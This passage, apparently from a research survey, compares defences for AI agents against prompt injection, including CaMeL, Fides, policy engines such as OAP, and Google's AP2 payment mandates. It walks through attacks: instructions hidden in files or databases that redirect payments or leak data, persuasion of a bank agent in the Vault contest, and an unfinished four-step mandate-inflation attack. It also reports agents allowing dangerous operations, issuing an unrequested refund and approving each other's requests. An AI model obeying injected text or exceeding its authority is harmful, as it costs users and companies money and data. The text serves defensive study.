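With its policies off, CaMeL stopped about 99% of attacks. Turning them on stopped the rest but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. Because there were only 16 distinct tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by 20 percentage points or more in either direction, but the drop was similar for both models. Garby and colleagues cite a similar result on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where CaMeL with policies completed 7 of 21.

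Much of the protection comes from fixing the program before the agent reads outside text. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of banking task and attack and found that in 97 of them, the attack needed a tool or file that the program for the user's task would never use. For example, an instruction to send money does nothing if the program only summarises recent transactions.

The planning model can also undo this protection. In one banking task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs with the policies off, the planning model wrote a program that accepted instructions from the file and had a branch for each available tool. Text in the file could then determine which action the agent took, and the attack succeeded. CaMeL's guarantee technically held, because the attacker used only branches that were already in the program.

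Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that defences of this kind have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They also use more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, than defences based on training or filtering. Task completion seems to fall less with stronger models. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

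### Fides: labels for secrecy and trust

Fides, a Microsoft design, keeps the ordinary loop in which the model chooses one action at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. An *integrity* label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a *confidentiality* label lists who may read it. If the agent derives *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* is trusted only if both sources are, and its permitted readers are

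readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Suppose the user, Alice, and Dana may all read the approved records, but only the user and Dana may read a salary file. A summary that draws on both sources may go to the user or Dana, but not to Alice.

When a tool returns untrusted data, Fides puts it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model process it. Unlike CaMeL's planning model, the main model can also open the variable, but this makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the policy then blocks consequential actions.

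With these labels, Fides can apply different rules to different parts of one action. For the email to Alice, it can require that trusted information determine both the decision to send and the recipient, but let the message depend on untrusted records.

A quarantined model can also answer in a restricted form. If the user asks the agent to check her email for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar, the agent needs a yes-or-no answer before it can continue. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could let the agent act on such an answer because it carries only one bit of information, too little to contain an instruction.

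They tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and also sorted the tasks by whether the agent has to inspect data before it can choose its next step:

| Environment | Next step depends on data | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0% of tasks | 75.0% completed | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
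| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the basic agent without checks and none against either agent with checks, so Fides's security came from the checks rather than from hiding data in variables. Hiding data let the agent complete more tasks under the same rules, except in travel, where GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. Using OpenAI's o1, which reasons better, raised the share of travel tasks completed from 41% to 68%.

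### Leaks in the tracking

Information-flow control protects data only where its tracking is complete, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. In one example, a program sets a variable called *rich* to true, then changes it to false if a customer's balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the program makes that change. When the balance is high, the variable stays true and unmarked, so a later line can send an email that reveals the balance is high.

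Retries cause a different leak. If a program fails, CaMeL has the planning model write another, and the software that manages these retries is outside the tracked part of the system. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit of it, and enough attempts could reveal all of it.

An attacker who can only plant text in documents would struggle to make the planning model write such programs, because that model never reads the documents. The leaks matter more if the model itself is compromised or if a company relies on CaMeL as a strict guarantee.

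As a replacement, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value, including the conversation with the model, carries a label. They gave a computer-checked proof that secrets cannot affect what an outsider observes, except through whether the program finishes. Their agent, Randori, tries its program on a simulated copy of the bank until the program works, and only then runs it on the real accounts. Failed attempts therefore reveal nothing and don't repeat real payments.

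Randori can also *endorse* data, which means relabelling something untrusted as trusted. The planning model decides what to endorse when it writes the program, before the agent has read any outside text. With its checks always on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking tasks using GPT-5.2 and 31 using MiMo-v2.5. CaMeL completed 18 with each model. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded.

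Part of this large improvement comes from letting the planning model grant exceptions. When a program endorses data, the theorem still guarantees that secrets are protected, but it no longer guarantees that untrusted data stays out of sensitive actions. The language does not stop the model from endorsing too much.

### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, but the protection can fail when agents hand work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, in which one read a database, another sent messages, and an orchestrator coordinated them. They asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and hid an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

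The database agent and the orchestrator both ran their programs as planned. The orchestrator then pasted the summary, along with the hidden instruction, into a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and added an email to the program. Claude Code's subagents pose a similar problem.

The remedy, *multi-CaMeL*, splits each agent-to-agent request into an instruction and a set of variables. Only the instruction goes to the receiving agent's planning model, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's result. The variables keep their records of origin when they pass to the next agent.

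Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents, with 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Most of the undefended average comes from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). The undefended rate for Fable 5 was 1.5%. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

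All of these tests ran without policies. They show that multi-CaMeL stops outside text from adding actions, but not how many tasks it would complete if policies also restricted where data may go. The design also assumes a strict hierarchy in which each agent takes instructions from one parent. It would need to be extended to cover agents that share a memory or message each other freely.

### Recovering after a refusal

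Labels can only become stricter as an agent works, so once the agent has opened one untrusted web page, a simple system will block every sensitive action for the rest of the task, including actions the user plainly requested. Kravchenko and colleagues designed APPA to give the agent legitimate ways to continue.

An agent can start a temporary copy of itself, called a *branch*, to read untrusted content. The branch may return only fields that the agent defined beforehand, such as a ticket number and a severity chosen from a list, and it cannot return free text. The system then discards the branch, and the main conversation can keep its original labels.

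If a call still breaks a policy, APPA sends the agent possible fixes, such as completing an earlier step or getting an approval. Each approval covers one exact call, as in Codex.

APPA also checks what a call would read. In one test, a single tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company. A check based only on what the agent has already read would allow the call, because the agent has not yet read the ledger. APPA works out which labels the call would produce and blocks it before the tool reads anything.

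No attacks succeeded in 1,320 test runs with these protections, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and prompt. Much of the task completion depended on recovery. On 20 corporate scenarios, one model completed about 88% of tasks with the full system, 56.5% without branches and 35.0% without the suggested remedies.

Kravchenko and colleagues also ran Fides on these scenarios, and it did far worse on both security and task completion. But the policies they gave it did not cover several of the rules under test, such as exactly who could receive a document, so the comparison is weak evidence about which design is better.

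### When the document is the instruction

Both of Randori's failures came from the same task and attack. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The planning model endorsed the file because the task was impossible otherwise, and the agent paid the attacker. CaMeL failed on the same kind of case in its original evaluation, and its developers considered such attacks out of scope.

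Garby and colleagues conclude that this is a limit of information-flow control in general. The labels correctly identify the file as the source of the payment details, but they cannot show whether it contains the bill the user meant. A policy can block all payment details that come from files, including those from legitimate bills, or it can allow them and let whoever last edited the file decide the payment details.

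The user chose the file and said that it should determine the payment, so its contents have more authority than a stray line in a record. But she presumably authorised only a payment to a particular supplier for roughly what she owed. If she had named the supplier or set a maximum amount, ordinary software could have checked the payment against those limits.

In Costa and colleagues' classification, the next step depends on data in more than 40% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, but in only 5% of its workspace tasks. Fixing the program in advance therefore suits an assistant that summarises records much better than one that works through an inbox of requests. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that, even without an attacker, most of CaMeL's failed tasks failed because the program could not respond to the data it read.

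### False data in a permitted field

An attacker who can't change which actions the agent takes can still change their content. For example, the attacker could plant instructions in a record telling the quarantined model to leave out a loss or double a sales figure. CaMeL would then send the altered summary only to Alice, as the user asked. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that a policy could require the message itself to come from trusted data. Such a policy would rule out summarising any record an outsider might have written.

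Restricting the format of the quarantined model's answer limits how much an attacker can say through it. If the model has to choose from a list of *n* categories, its answer carries at most log₂ *n* bits. With eight categories, that is three bits, which is too few to spell out an instruction such as "email the ledger to this address".

Restricting an answer to permitted values does not limit the harm a wrong answer can do, because a single bit can change "reject this invoice" to "approve it". Kravchenko and colleagues warn that a compromised branch can return a permitted value that is false, and they leave the company to decide whether to trust it. A restricted answer seems safe for choosing an email's subject line, but a payment approval needs a separate source of evidence.

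### Who writes the labels and policies

Someone at the company, rather than the user, normally has to write these rules, labelling each data source, listing who may read it and deciding which tools need trusted inputs. The operator therefore authorises these limits, as it does with the fixed rules behind intent certificates.

The choice of policy can matter as much as the technology that enforces it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo, using the same agent and enforcement software. The agent completed 62.5% of tasks under a policy based on where data came from and 33.2% under the Fides policy.

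Benchmarks also make labelling look easier than it is. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it relied on knowing in advance where the attacks would appear, which a company has to guess. If a company labels a shared folder as trusted when an outsider can write to it, the system will treat the outsider's text as trusted. Labelling everything as untrusted avoids this problem, but then the agent will keep stopping for permission.

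### How often the user must approve exceptions

Kolluri and colleagues, also at Microsoft, argue that completion rates understate the benefit of these defences, because many agents without them ask the user to approve every consequential action. An agent with information-flow control needs approval only when a policy check fails. They counted the approvals agents needed to complete AgentDojo's 97 tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals, a basic agent with labels and policies needed 32.4, and Fides needed 18.8.

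Their own agent, Prudentia, builds on Fides and tells the planning model which policies apply, so that it can look for a compliant plan. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, roughly one for every four completed tasks, while Fides needed 36.8, roughly one for every two. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks overall, 73.2% compared with 75.7%.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data instead of approving actions. If a to-do list in an email has ten items that each require a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once or approve ten actions separately. Endorsing once may be better, because people can tire of repeated approvals and review them less carefully. But endorsement permits much more than approving individual actions, because it lets everything in the email influence the agent, including a line the user overlooked.

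These results assume that the user always makes the right choice, which is optimistic given how Anthropic's paid testers behaved. Fewer requests should help, particularly if each one shows where the data came from. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such requests to future work.

On WASP, a benchmark in which agents post comments or upvote posts on simulated websites, Prudentia stopped every attack and needed no approvals. Attacks hijacked the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. The agent never had to read other people's posts to decide what to do next, and these designs work best on such tasks.

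### The user's own request

CaMeL, Fides and Prudentia all treat the user's message as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude hostile instructions in the user's prompt and cases where the model misunderstands the task.

CaMeL would therefore offer little protection in the case of the request to "clean up old branches." The planning model could write a program that deletes branches on the server without any influence from outside text, so a policy that checks only for untrusted data would allow the deletion. Auto mode's classifier is better suited to this case.

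The same applies to the prompt that a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting. Its instruction to send credentials to an outside address would reach CaMeL's planning model as part of the user's request. The policy would determine whether the system blocked it. Kolluri and colleagues' rule for tools that send data out allows a call if the decision to make it was trusted *or* every recipient may read the data. The pasted instruction counts as trusted, so the credentials would go out. A rule requiring both conditions would stop them, but it would also stop a user from deliberately sharing a document with someone new.

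With the hosted analysis service, a planning model that has read only the user's request could still choose to upload the full customer dataset. The either-or rule would allow this because no outside text influenced the choice. CaMeL can show that no document influenced the decision, but it cannot show that the user authorised the upload.

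## Pre-action authorization: company rules that decide what an agent may do

Users sometimes lack the authority to approve what they ask an agent to do. When a support worker asks an agent to refund a customer, the money belongs to the company, which usually has a written policy on who may receive a refund and how much. Several recent systems turn such policies into ordinary software that checks each tool call before it runs. Whether the call runs then depends on the policy, which neither the user nor the model can overrule.

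Uchibeke (2026) calls this *pre-action authorization* in *Before the Tool Call* and presents a design for it, the Open Agent Passport (OAP). Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops OAP's software and ran its main test, so the evidence for OAP comes from someone who gains if companies adopt it.

### How a tool call reaches the rules

Agent frameworks such as Claude Code and LangChain let a company add a *hook*, which is code that runs before every tool call. OAP uses the hook to put each call through these steps:

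1. *Intercept.* The model proposes a call, such as a $60 refund. The framework holds the call until the policy engine answers.
2. *Collect the inputs.* The engine receives the call with the values the agent filled in, the agent's *passport* and a *policy pack*. The passport is a signed file that lists what the agent may do and its limits, such as $5,000 per payment. The pack contains the rules for one kind of action, such as refunds.
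3. *Check the passport.* The engine refuses the call if the passport is out of date or suspended, or if it does not list this kind of action.
4. *Apply the rules.* Each rule is a condition that leads to a refusal, such as an amount above the agent's limit.
5. *Answer.* The engine returns *allow*, *deny* or *escalate*. A denial includes a reason that the agent can pass on to the user. Escalation sends the call to a person.
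6. *Record.* The engine logs the agent, the tool, the values, the decision and the time, and signs the entry.

If the engine is unavailable or has no rules for an action, the call fails by default. Uchibeke writes the whole process as

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L),

where T is the tool call, P the passport, Π the policy pack, D the decision and L the log entry.

This function uses no language model. Its rules only compare numbers and look for values in lists, so the same inputs always give the same answer. Language models are much less consistent. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then gave each the same 150 cases five times. Depending on the model, repeated answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. The models allowed 78.1% of the dangerous operations, partly because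 one of them treated the words "please execute this" as authorisation.

The engine can stop only what passes through the hook. It cannot stop an attacker who controls the framework, or a program that an allowed command starts and that then does further damage. Uchibeke therefore recommends running agents in a sandbox as well. A sandbox alone would not be enough, because if an agent with a $100 limit is allowed to contact the payment service, the sandbox would let it make a $500 charge.

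### A refund rule

Suppose an online shop gives its support staff an agent that can issue refunds, under three invented rules. The agent may never refund more than $500. The customer must have bought the item within the last 30 days. A manager must approve any refund above $100. If *a* is the amount in dollars and *d* the number of days since the purchase, the engine should return

- *deny* if a > 500 or d > 30;
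- *escalate* if 100 < a ≤ 500 and d ≤ 30, unless a manager has approved this refund;
- *allow* in all other cases.

| Proposed refund | Days since purchase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 10 | Allow |
| $300 | 10 | Escalate to a manager |
| $800 | 10 | Deny |
| $60 | 45 | Deny |

In the last row, a customer of twelve years reports that her kettle broke after 45 days, and the support worker wants to refund her. The agent reads the customer's history, agrees and proposes the refund, but the engine refuses it. The worker's explicit request would count strongly in favour of the action in Claude Code's auto mode, but it has no effect here because the shop never gave the worker the right to make exceptions. The refusal may be bad for business, but the shop can change the rule or let a manager handle such cases outside the agent.

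Now suppose another customer asks where her $80 headphones are. She ordered them six days ago, and the courier's tracking page lists them for delivery that afternoon. She hasn't asked for a refund, but the agent refunds the full price because that closes the complaint quickly. The engine allows the refund because the amount is under $100 and the purchase is recent. The customer will now get the headphones for free.

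The engine applied its rules correctly. Those rules define which refunds the shop will tolerate, but they do not determine whether a particular refund is a sensible response to a particular complaint. Uchibeke does not include harmful side effects of permitted actions among the threats OAP defends against. Tallam likewise accepts that such a system will not improve an agent that keeps proposing poor but authorised actions.

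A second check against the user's request would catch some of these cases. Oracle has built a prototype that locks the user's request at the start, then tests each action against both the request and company policy. In its example, a user who may read and delete files asks to see a sales report. The prototype blocks the agent from deleting the report because the user didn't ask for that, and from opening another team's report because company policy forbids it. The same design could block the support worker's refund if she had typed "find out where this parcel is". But if she had typed "sort out this complaint", that would arguably cover a refund, so the refund would pass both checks.

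OAP's published refund pack resembles the invented rule. It requires an amount, a currency and a reason code, and checks them against the agent's limits. The manager's approval fits OAP less well because, in the algorithm as printed, rules can only refuse a call, and a single passport setting controls escalation. Turning that setting on would send every otherwise permitted call to a person, even a $5 refund. Uchibeke had specified the escalation step but not yet built it into the software, so companies that needed human approval had to add it in their own applications.

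### The bank agent test

APort runs a public contest called Vault, in which people try to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. The top level offered a $5,000 prize. By March 2026, the contest had produced 1,151 sessions and 4,437 policy decisions. Uchibeke compares its easiest level, which had high limits and allowed any recipient, with its hardest:

| | Permissive policy | Strict policy |
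|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Decisions by the policy engine | 586 | 1,911 |
| Successful attempts | 588 | 0 |
| Success rate | 74.6% | 0% |

Seven of the successes under the permissive policy came before APort had fully connected the engine, which is why successes outnumber decisions in that column.

Under the permissive policy, the engine allowed 581 of the 586 calls it received. The 74.6% therefore mainly measures how often people persuaded the model to propose a transfer. Under the strict policy, the model still proposed transfers, sometimes after participants had convinced it that the transfers were legitimate and urgent, but the engine refused them all. This is good evidence that persuading the model does not help an attacker when a rule forbids the action.

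The contest is much weaker evidence that a company can write a rule that stops attackers and still lets customers pay their bills. Uchibeke describes the strict policy in one place as having "zero capabilities, $0 limit" and in another as permitting transfers to listed recipients within set limits. If the first description is right, no transfer could have succeeded, whatever anyone told the agent. In 1,453 of the contest's 2,419 refusals, the passport did not include the requested kind of action, which fits the first description. The contest also had no ordinary customers, so it could not measure wrongful refusals.

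The participants were volunteers who chose which level to attempt and could not read the policy. They mostly tried persuasion, so the contest provides little evidence about technical attacks on the hook or the passport.

Other systems give some idea of how often rules block harmless work. Jing's rule-based gate refused 11.1% of harmless tasks, about six of 54. Microsoft's network system, with rules written by the teams that own the tools, refused only 0.3% of legitimate operations. The two sets of tasks are very different, but the gap suggests that the refusal rate depends heavily on how closely the rules fit the work. Uchibeke also cites PCAS, a separate design with a richer rule language. PCAS raised compliance with written policies from 48% to 93% across several leading models.

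### Facts that the agent fills in

An exact rule gives a wrong answer if its inputs are wrong. Suppose the customer with the broken kettle writes that she bought it last week. If the refund tool takes the purchase date from the agent, the agent may copy her claim into the call. The engine then compares 7 days with the 30-day limit and allows the refund.

OAP's rules can use only the values in the call and the limits in the passport. This makes them fast and predictable, but it also means the engine cannot find the real purchase date. The reason code in the refund pack has the same weakness. If the agent chooses the code, the engine can confirm that "damaged" is an accepted reason, but not that the kettle was damaged. The explanation that comes with a refusal might even help a determined agent try again with another code.

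The shop's own software can fetch the date from the order records and add it to the call, so that the agent supplies only an order number. The agent could still supply the wrong number, so the software should also check that the order belongs to the customer who complained. CaMeL's tracking of where data came from would help, because a rule could accept a date from the order system and reject one from an email.

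Some facts aren't recorded in any database. For example, the only evidence that a kettle arrived damaged may be the customer's word and a photograph. The shop then has to accept some false claims, as it does when human staff handle them, or send these cases to a person.

### Small refunds that add up

Under the invented rule, a $270 refund needs a manager's approval, but three $90 refunds on the same order do not, because the engine checks each call separately. Banks call this splitting *structuring*. Uchibeke lists it as a limitation of OAP and describes a draft of the next version that keeps running totals for each agent.

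For a single order, the remedy is simple arithmetic. The shop adds up all earlier refunds on the order, S, and requires a manager's approval whenever

S + a > 100.

A second $90 refund would bring the total to $180 and go to a manager. The total has to include every way of paying the customer, or the agent could get around the limit by issuing store credit. It also has to include payments by other agents. The formal model of Agentic Access Control addresses this with shared spending limits.

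Tallam's five-plane architecture, published in June 2026, is a more general approach. Its central component, the *reasoning plane*, makes each decision using a record of what the agent has already done in the session. The other four planes, which carry out the decision, are the company's existing controls on networks, identities, devices and data.

This record lets the reasoning plane act once an agent has read a confidential document, by removing the agent's permission to send anything outside the company for the rest of the session. If the agent later tries to message an outsider, the call fails. The company can instead ask the user at that point, which seems better when she might have a good reason to share the document.

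The rule covers one session. If the agent saves its summary to a shared folder and another session emails the file, the second session needs a record that the file is confidential, such as the labels in Fides.

For refunds, Tallam ties the approval requirement to the power to pay out value, whatever tool the agent uses, so an agent could not avoid a manager by issuing credits or changing a subscription. This does not by itself stop an agent from splitting a large payout into smaller ones. If only payouts above $100 need approval, the system still has to add up the smaller ones. Requiring approval for every payout would avoid this, but the manager would then have to review even $5 credits.

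Tallam also wants the reasoning plane to examine the agent's whole plan before the first step, so that it could reject three $90 refunds before the agent pays any of them. But few agent frameworks expose the plan in a form that outside software can check. The evidence for the rest of the architecture is also limited. Tallam, who gives an address at the company Kamiwaza, tested the decision-making core with a simulated agent and simulated company systems. In a replay of the confidential document example, the core removed the permission as intended. Decisions took an average of about 5 to 15 millionths of a second, so tracking earlier actions need not slow an agent down.

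### Why a second agent is a weak approver

Separation of duties began in accounting, and RBAC can enforce it between a requester and an approver. Fraud then requires two willing people, and a second person has a chance to catch an honest mistake. Tallam applies the rule to bank transfers by requiring explicit approval for each one, because nobody can silently reverse a payment.

To save the manager's time, a company could have one agent propose a refund and a second agent approve it. Jing cites Microsoft guidance that recommends a similar split, with one agent preparing financial transactions and another validating them. But Jing also quotes a warning from an industry analysis that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". If the refund agent can start the approving agent or write its instructions, the second approval adds almost no protection. The company can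 prevent this by having the policy engine choose the approver and pass it the original order.

The harder problem is that two agents tend to make the same mistakes. The chance that a bad refund gets through is

P(first agent wrong) × P(second agent misses it, given that the first was wrong).

Suppose two agents each misjudge 5% of refunds. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on 0.25% of refunds. If the second agent misses half of the first one's mistakes, both will be wrong on 2.5%, ten times as many. Two copies of the same model reading the same misleading email could both be wrong even more often.

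Using a model from another company as the checker may not help much. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) reviews evidence that models from different providers make correlated errors, and that models acting as judges prefer their own output. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) replaced an open-weight checking model, Gemma-4-31B, with the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5. The rate of serious errors was 2.1 percentage points higher after the change (95% interval from 4.3 points lower to 8.4 points higher). Where the agent was also Gemma, so that the model had been checking itself before the change, the rate fell by 2.1 points (interval from 10.0 points lower to 5.9 points higher). These intervals don't rule out a useful improvement, but the results give a company no reason to count on one.

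*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a checker's independence depends on who developed it, what information it receives, what it aims for and how its errors relate to those of the model it checks. A company can measure how the errors relate by testing both models on the same cases and counting how often the checker fails where the first model failed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) advises companies to find out which agents share a base model, training data or style of prompt, especially when one agent checks another.

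People share blind spots too, and Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. A manager still has advantages over a second agent. She can phone the customer, she may remember a similar complaint, and she is accountable for her decision separately from the person who asked. She loses much of this if she receives only the agent's own summary and an "approve" button.

A policy engine is a better second check than another model for anything the shop can express as a rule, because a persuasive email can mislead both agents but can't change the result of a numerical comparison, such as whether 300 is greater than 100.

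### How many companies can check what their agents did

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said their organisations now let AI make decisions and take actions that a person would have had to approve a year earlier. Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The survey covered ten markets and came from Illumio (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*), a security vendor with an interest in the problem.

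The 70% figure does not mean that these organisations have given up human approval altogether, since only about three in ten respondents would let an agent change a production environment or run a security investigation with nobody checking its work. Answers about auditing also depended on the wording. When the survey asked more loosely about visibility into how AI accesses data and systems, 84% said they had it.

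Only a quarter of respondents chose explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls on AI, making it the least popular option. Yet most agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio executive, told Zorz that companies find it hard to say what a new agent should be allowed to do and do not want to disrupt a useful workflow. He said they plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

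Specialists give such limits a higher priority. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders in industry, government and research to rank what the field most needs. The respondents ranked permission frameworks for agents, with detailed permissions that policy can govern, third in importance. The paper discloses that some of its contributors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

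A policy engine would give companies a log of every call it checked, but the log also needs testing. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at the same time, 9.66% of the records disappeared without warning, and with eight programs, 31.32% disappeared. Tallam linked each record to the one before it, so that a deletion would break the chain. This detected 88.2% of deletions but missed those at the end of the log, where no later record could reveal the gap. Regularly signing the latest record raised detection to 100%.

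Even a complete log would list the refund for the headphones as a permitted payment of $80. To find the mistake, an auditor would also need the customer's message and the courier's tracking page.

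## Agent Payments Protocol: signed proof of what the buyer authorised

A shop can check refunds against its own rules because it is spending its own money. When an agent buys something, it spends the buyer's money. The seller and the bank haven't seen the buyer's request, but they have to decide whether she agreed to the purchase.

In an ordinary online card payment, the buyer sees the seller and the amount on a checkout page and confirms the payment. An agent told to buy shoes once the price drops may choose the seller and the time of purchase itself, while the buyer is asleep. The seller then receives valid card details but no evidence that the buyer wanted this purchase.

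Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to supply that evidence. The agent presents signed records called *mandates* when it pays. The current version, v0.2, dates from April 2026. That month, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets secure login standards, announced it would develop standards for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent design.

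### Roles and mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles, and one company may play several of them:

- The *shopping agent* finds the product, fills the basket and makes the purchase.
- The *merchant* sells the goods and signs the basket with its price.
- The *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, holds the buyer's payment details and releases them for a particular purchase.
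- The *merchant payment processor* handles the payment for the merchant.
- The *trusted surface* is the screen on which the buyer reads and approves a mandate.

The trusted surface must not use a language model. AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker and require ordinary software to do all the checking.

A *Checkout Mandate* shows the merchant what the agent may buy. A *Payment Mandate* shows the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network what the agent may pay. Because the two are separate, the card network, for example, need not learn what is in the basket. Each mandate can be *closed*, covering one specific purchase, or *open*, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find.

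### A purchase the buyer confirms

Suppose a buyer asks her agent for one pair of gold trainers in a women's size 9, for at most $200. The agent finds them for $199. This adapts an example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. If she is present, the purchase goes through these steps:

1. *Price.* The merchant signs a checkout record that lists the trainers, the $199 total and the returns policy.
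2. *Draft.* The agent selects a card and drafts both closed mandates. Each contains a *hash* of the merchant's record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record.
3. *Approve.* The trusted surface displays the contents. The buyer confirms them, for instance with a face scan, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
4. *Release.* The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
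5. *Complete.* The merchant checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the basket it signed, and the processor checks that the token belongs to that basket. Both return signed receipts.

The buyer's $200 limit does not appear in these records. The closed Payment Mandate contains only the exact price, so if the agent had found the trainers for $230 and she had approved the purchase, every check would have passed. She has to enforce the limit herself by checking the price on the screen. This should be easier than judging a shell command in Claude Code, because she can understand a price and a product name.

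An ordinary checkout page can often do the same job, as AP2 acknowledges. The mandates matter more when the buyer is away.

### The same purchase while the buyer is away

Before the buyer leaves, the agent drafts two open mandates and she approves them on the trusted surface. In the documentation's example, the open Checkout Mandate lets the agent buy one pair of the named trainers from one named merchant, and the open Payment Mandate lets it pay that merchant up to $200. Both mandates expire after an hour and contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.

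When the agent finds the trainers, it drafts the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. It presents the open and closed versions together, and each company checks that the purchase fits the limits. For an amount *a* in cents, the credential provider requires

0 ≤ a ≤ 20,000.

The $199 price passes, but $205 would fail. The merchant must check that every item in the basket matches exactly one thing the buyer asked for, with nothing left over on either side, so the agent cannot add socks or order a second pair.

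| | Buyer present | Buyer away |
|---|---|---|
| What she approves | This basket, price, seller and card | Acceptable items and sellers, and a maximum price |
| Who signs the closed mandates | The trusted surface | The agent |
| What the agent still decides after she approves | Nothing about the purchase | When to buy, and which permitted item, seller and price |
| What the merchant checks | The basket is the one it signed | The same, and that the items and seller are allowed |
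| What the credential provider checks | The payment is the one she approved | The same agent key, and that the amount and payee are allowed |

An open Payment Mandate can also cover repeated purchases, such as one a month for a year. The verifier then has to keep a running total, as the shop does to catch split refunds, and refuse any payment that would take the total over the budget.

For a single purchase, AP2 forbids the agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has a signed receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. Enforcing this rule depends partly on the agent's provider. The documentation recommends putting the signing key behind ordinary software that the language model cannot override. Credential providers and processors may also reject overlapping purchases, but they are not required to. A buyer whose agent lacks that software could end up with two pairs of trainers unless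 one of those companies rejects the second purchase.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the right key signed exactly these contents. For a purchase made while the buyer was away, the chain of signatures also proves that the purchase was within the limits in the open mandates.

AP2 allows the signing key to belong to either the buyer or the company that provides the agent. In the first arrangement, the trusted surface signs with a credential that an outside issuer, such as a bank, has given the buyer. In the second, the provider signs with its own key after obtaining her consent on its own screen, so the merchant relies on the provider's word that she agreed. That may be good enough for a $199 purchase, but it is weaker evidence in a dispute between the buyer and the provider.

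A signature also cannot prove that she understood what she approved. She may have missed that the returns policy excludes sale items, or she may have approved the mandate as quickly as Anthropic's paid testers approved commands.

A purchase can also pass every check and still be a poor choice. If the mandate allows two merchants and one sells the trainers for $150, the agent may buy them from the other for $199. AP2's designers accept that prompt injection could cause such choices and aim to limit the possible loss. Here the limits cap the payment at $200 but do not make the agent look for a better price.

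Loose instructions are harder still. If she asks for "a nice present for my sister, up to $200", somebody has to turn "a nice present" into a list of product numbers or leave the items unrestricted. Limits are optional in open mandates, so a mandate could allow any product. The merchant can refuse to proceed until the buyer returns and confirms, but it also has an incentive to make the sale. The protocol doesn't specify how the agent works out what she wants, which is the step that caused most of the problems for intent certificates.

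### How a $50 request became an $80 limit

The agent drafts the limits that it will later have to obey. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, built a test system to find out what an attacker could do with this. In their main example, a user asks for one camera costing no more than $50, and the attack has four steps:

1. The agent's provider releases a new prompt for the part of the agent that compares draft mandates with the user's request. The old prompt flagged any limit above the user's. The new one accepts a higher limit if the circumstances seem to justify it.
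2. A dishonest merchant writes in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom".
3. The merchant's pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee. The agent copies the range into the open Payment Mandate and leaves out any restriction on who receives the money.
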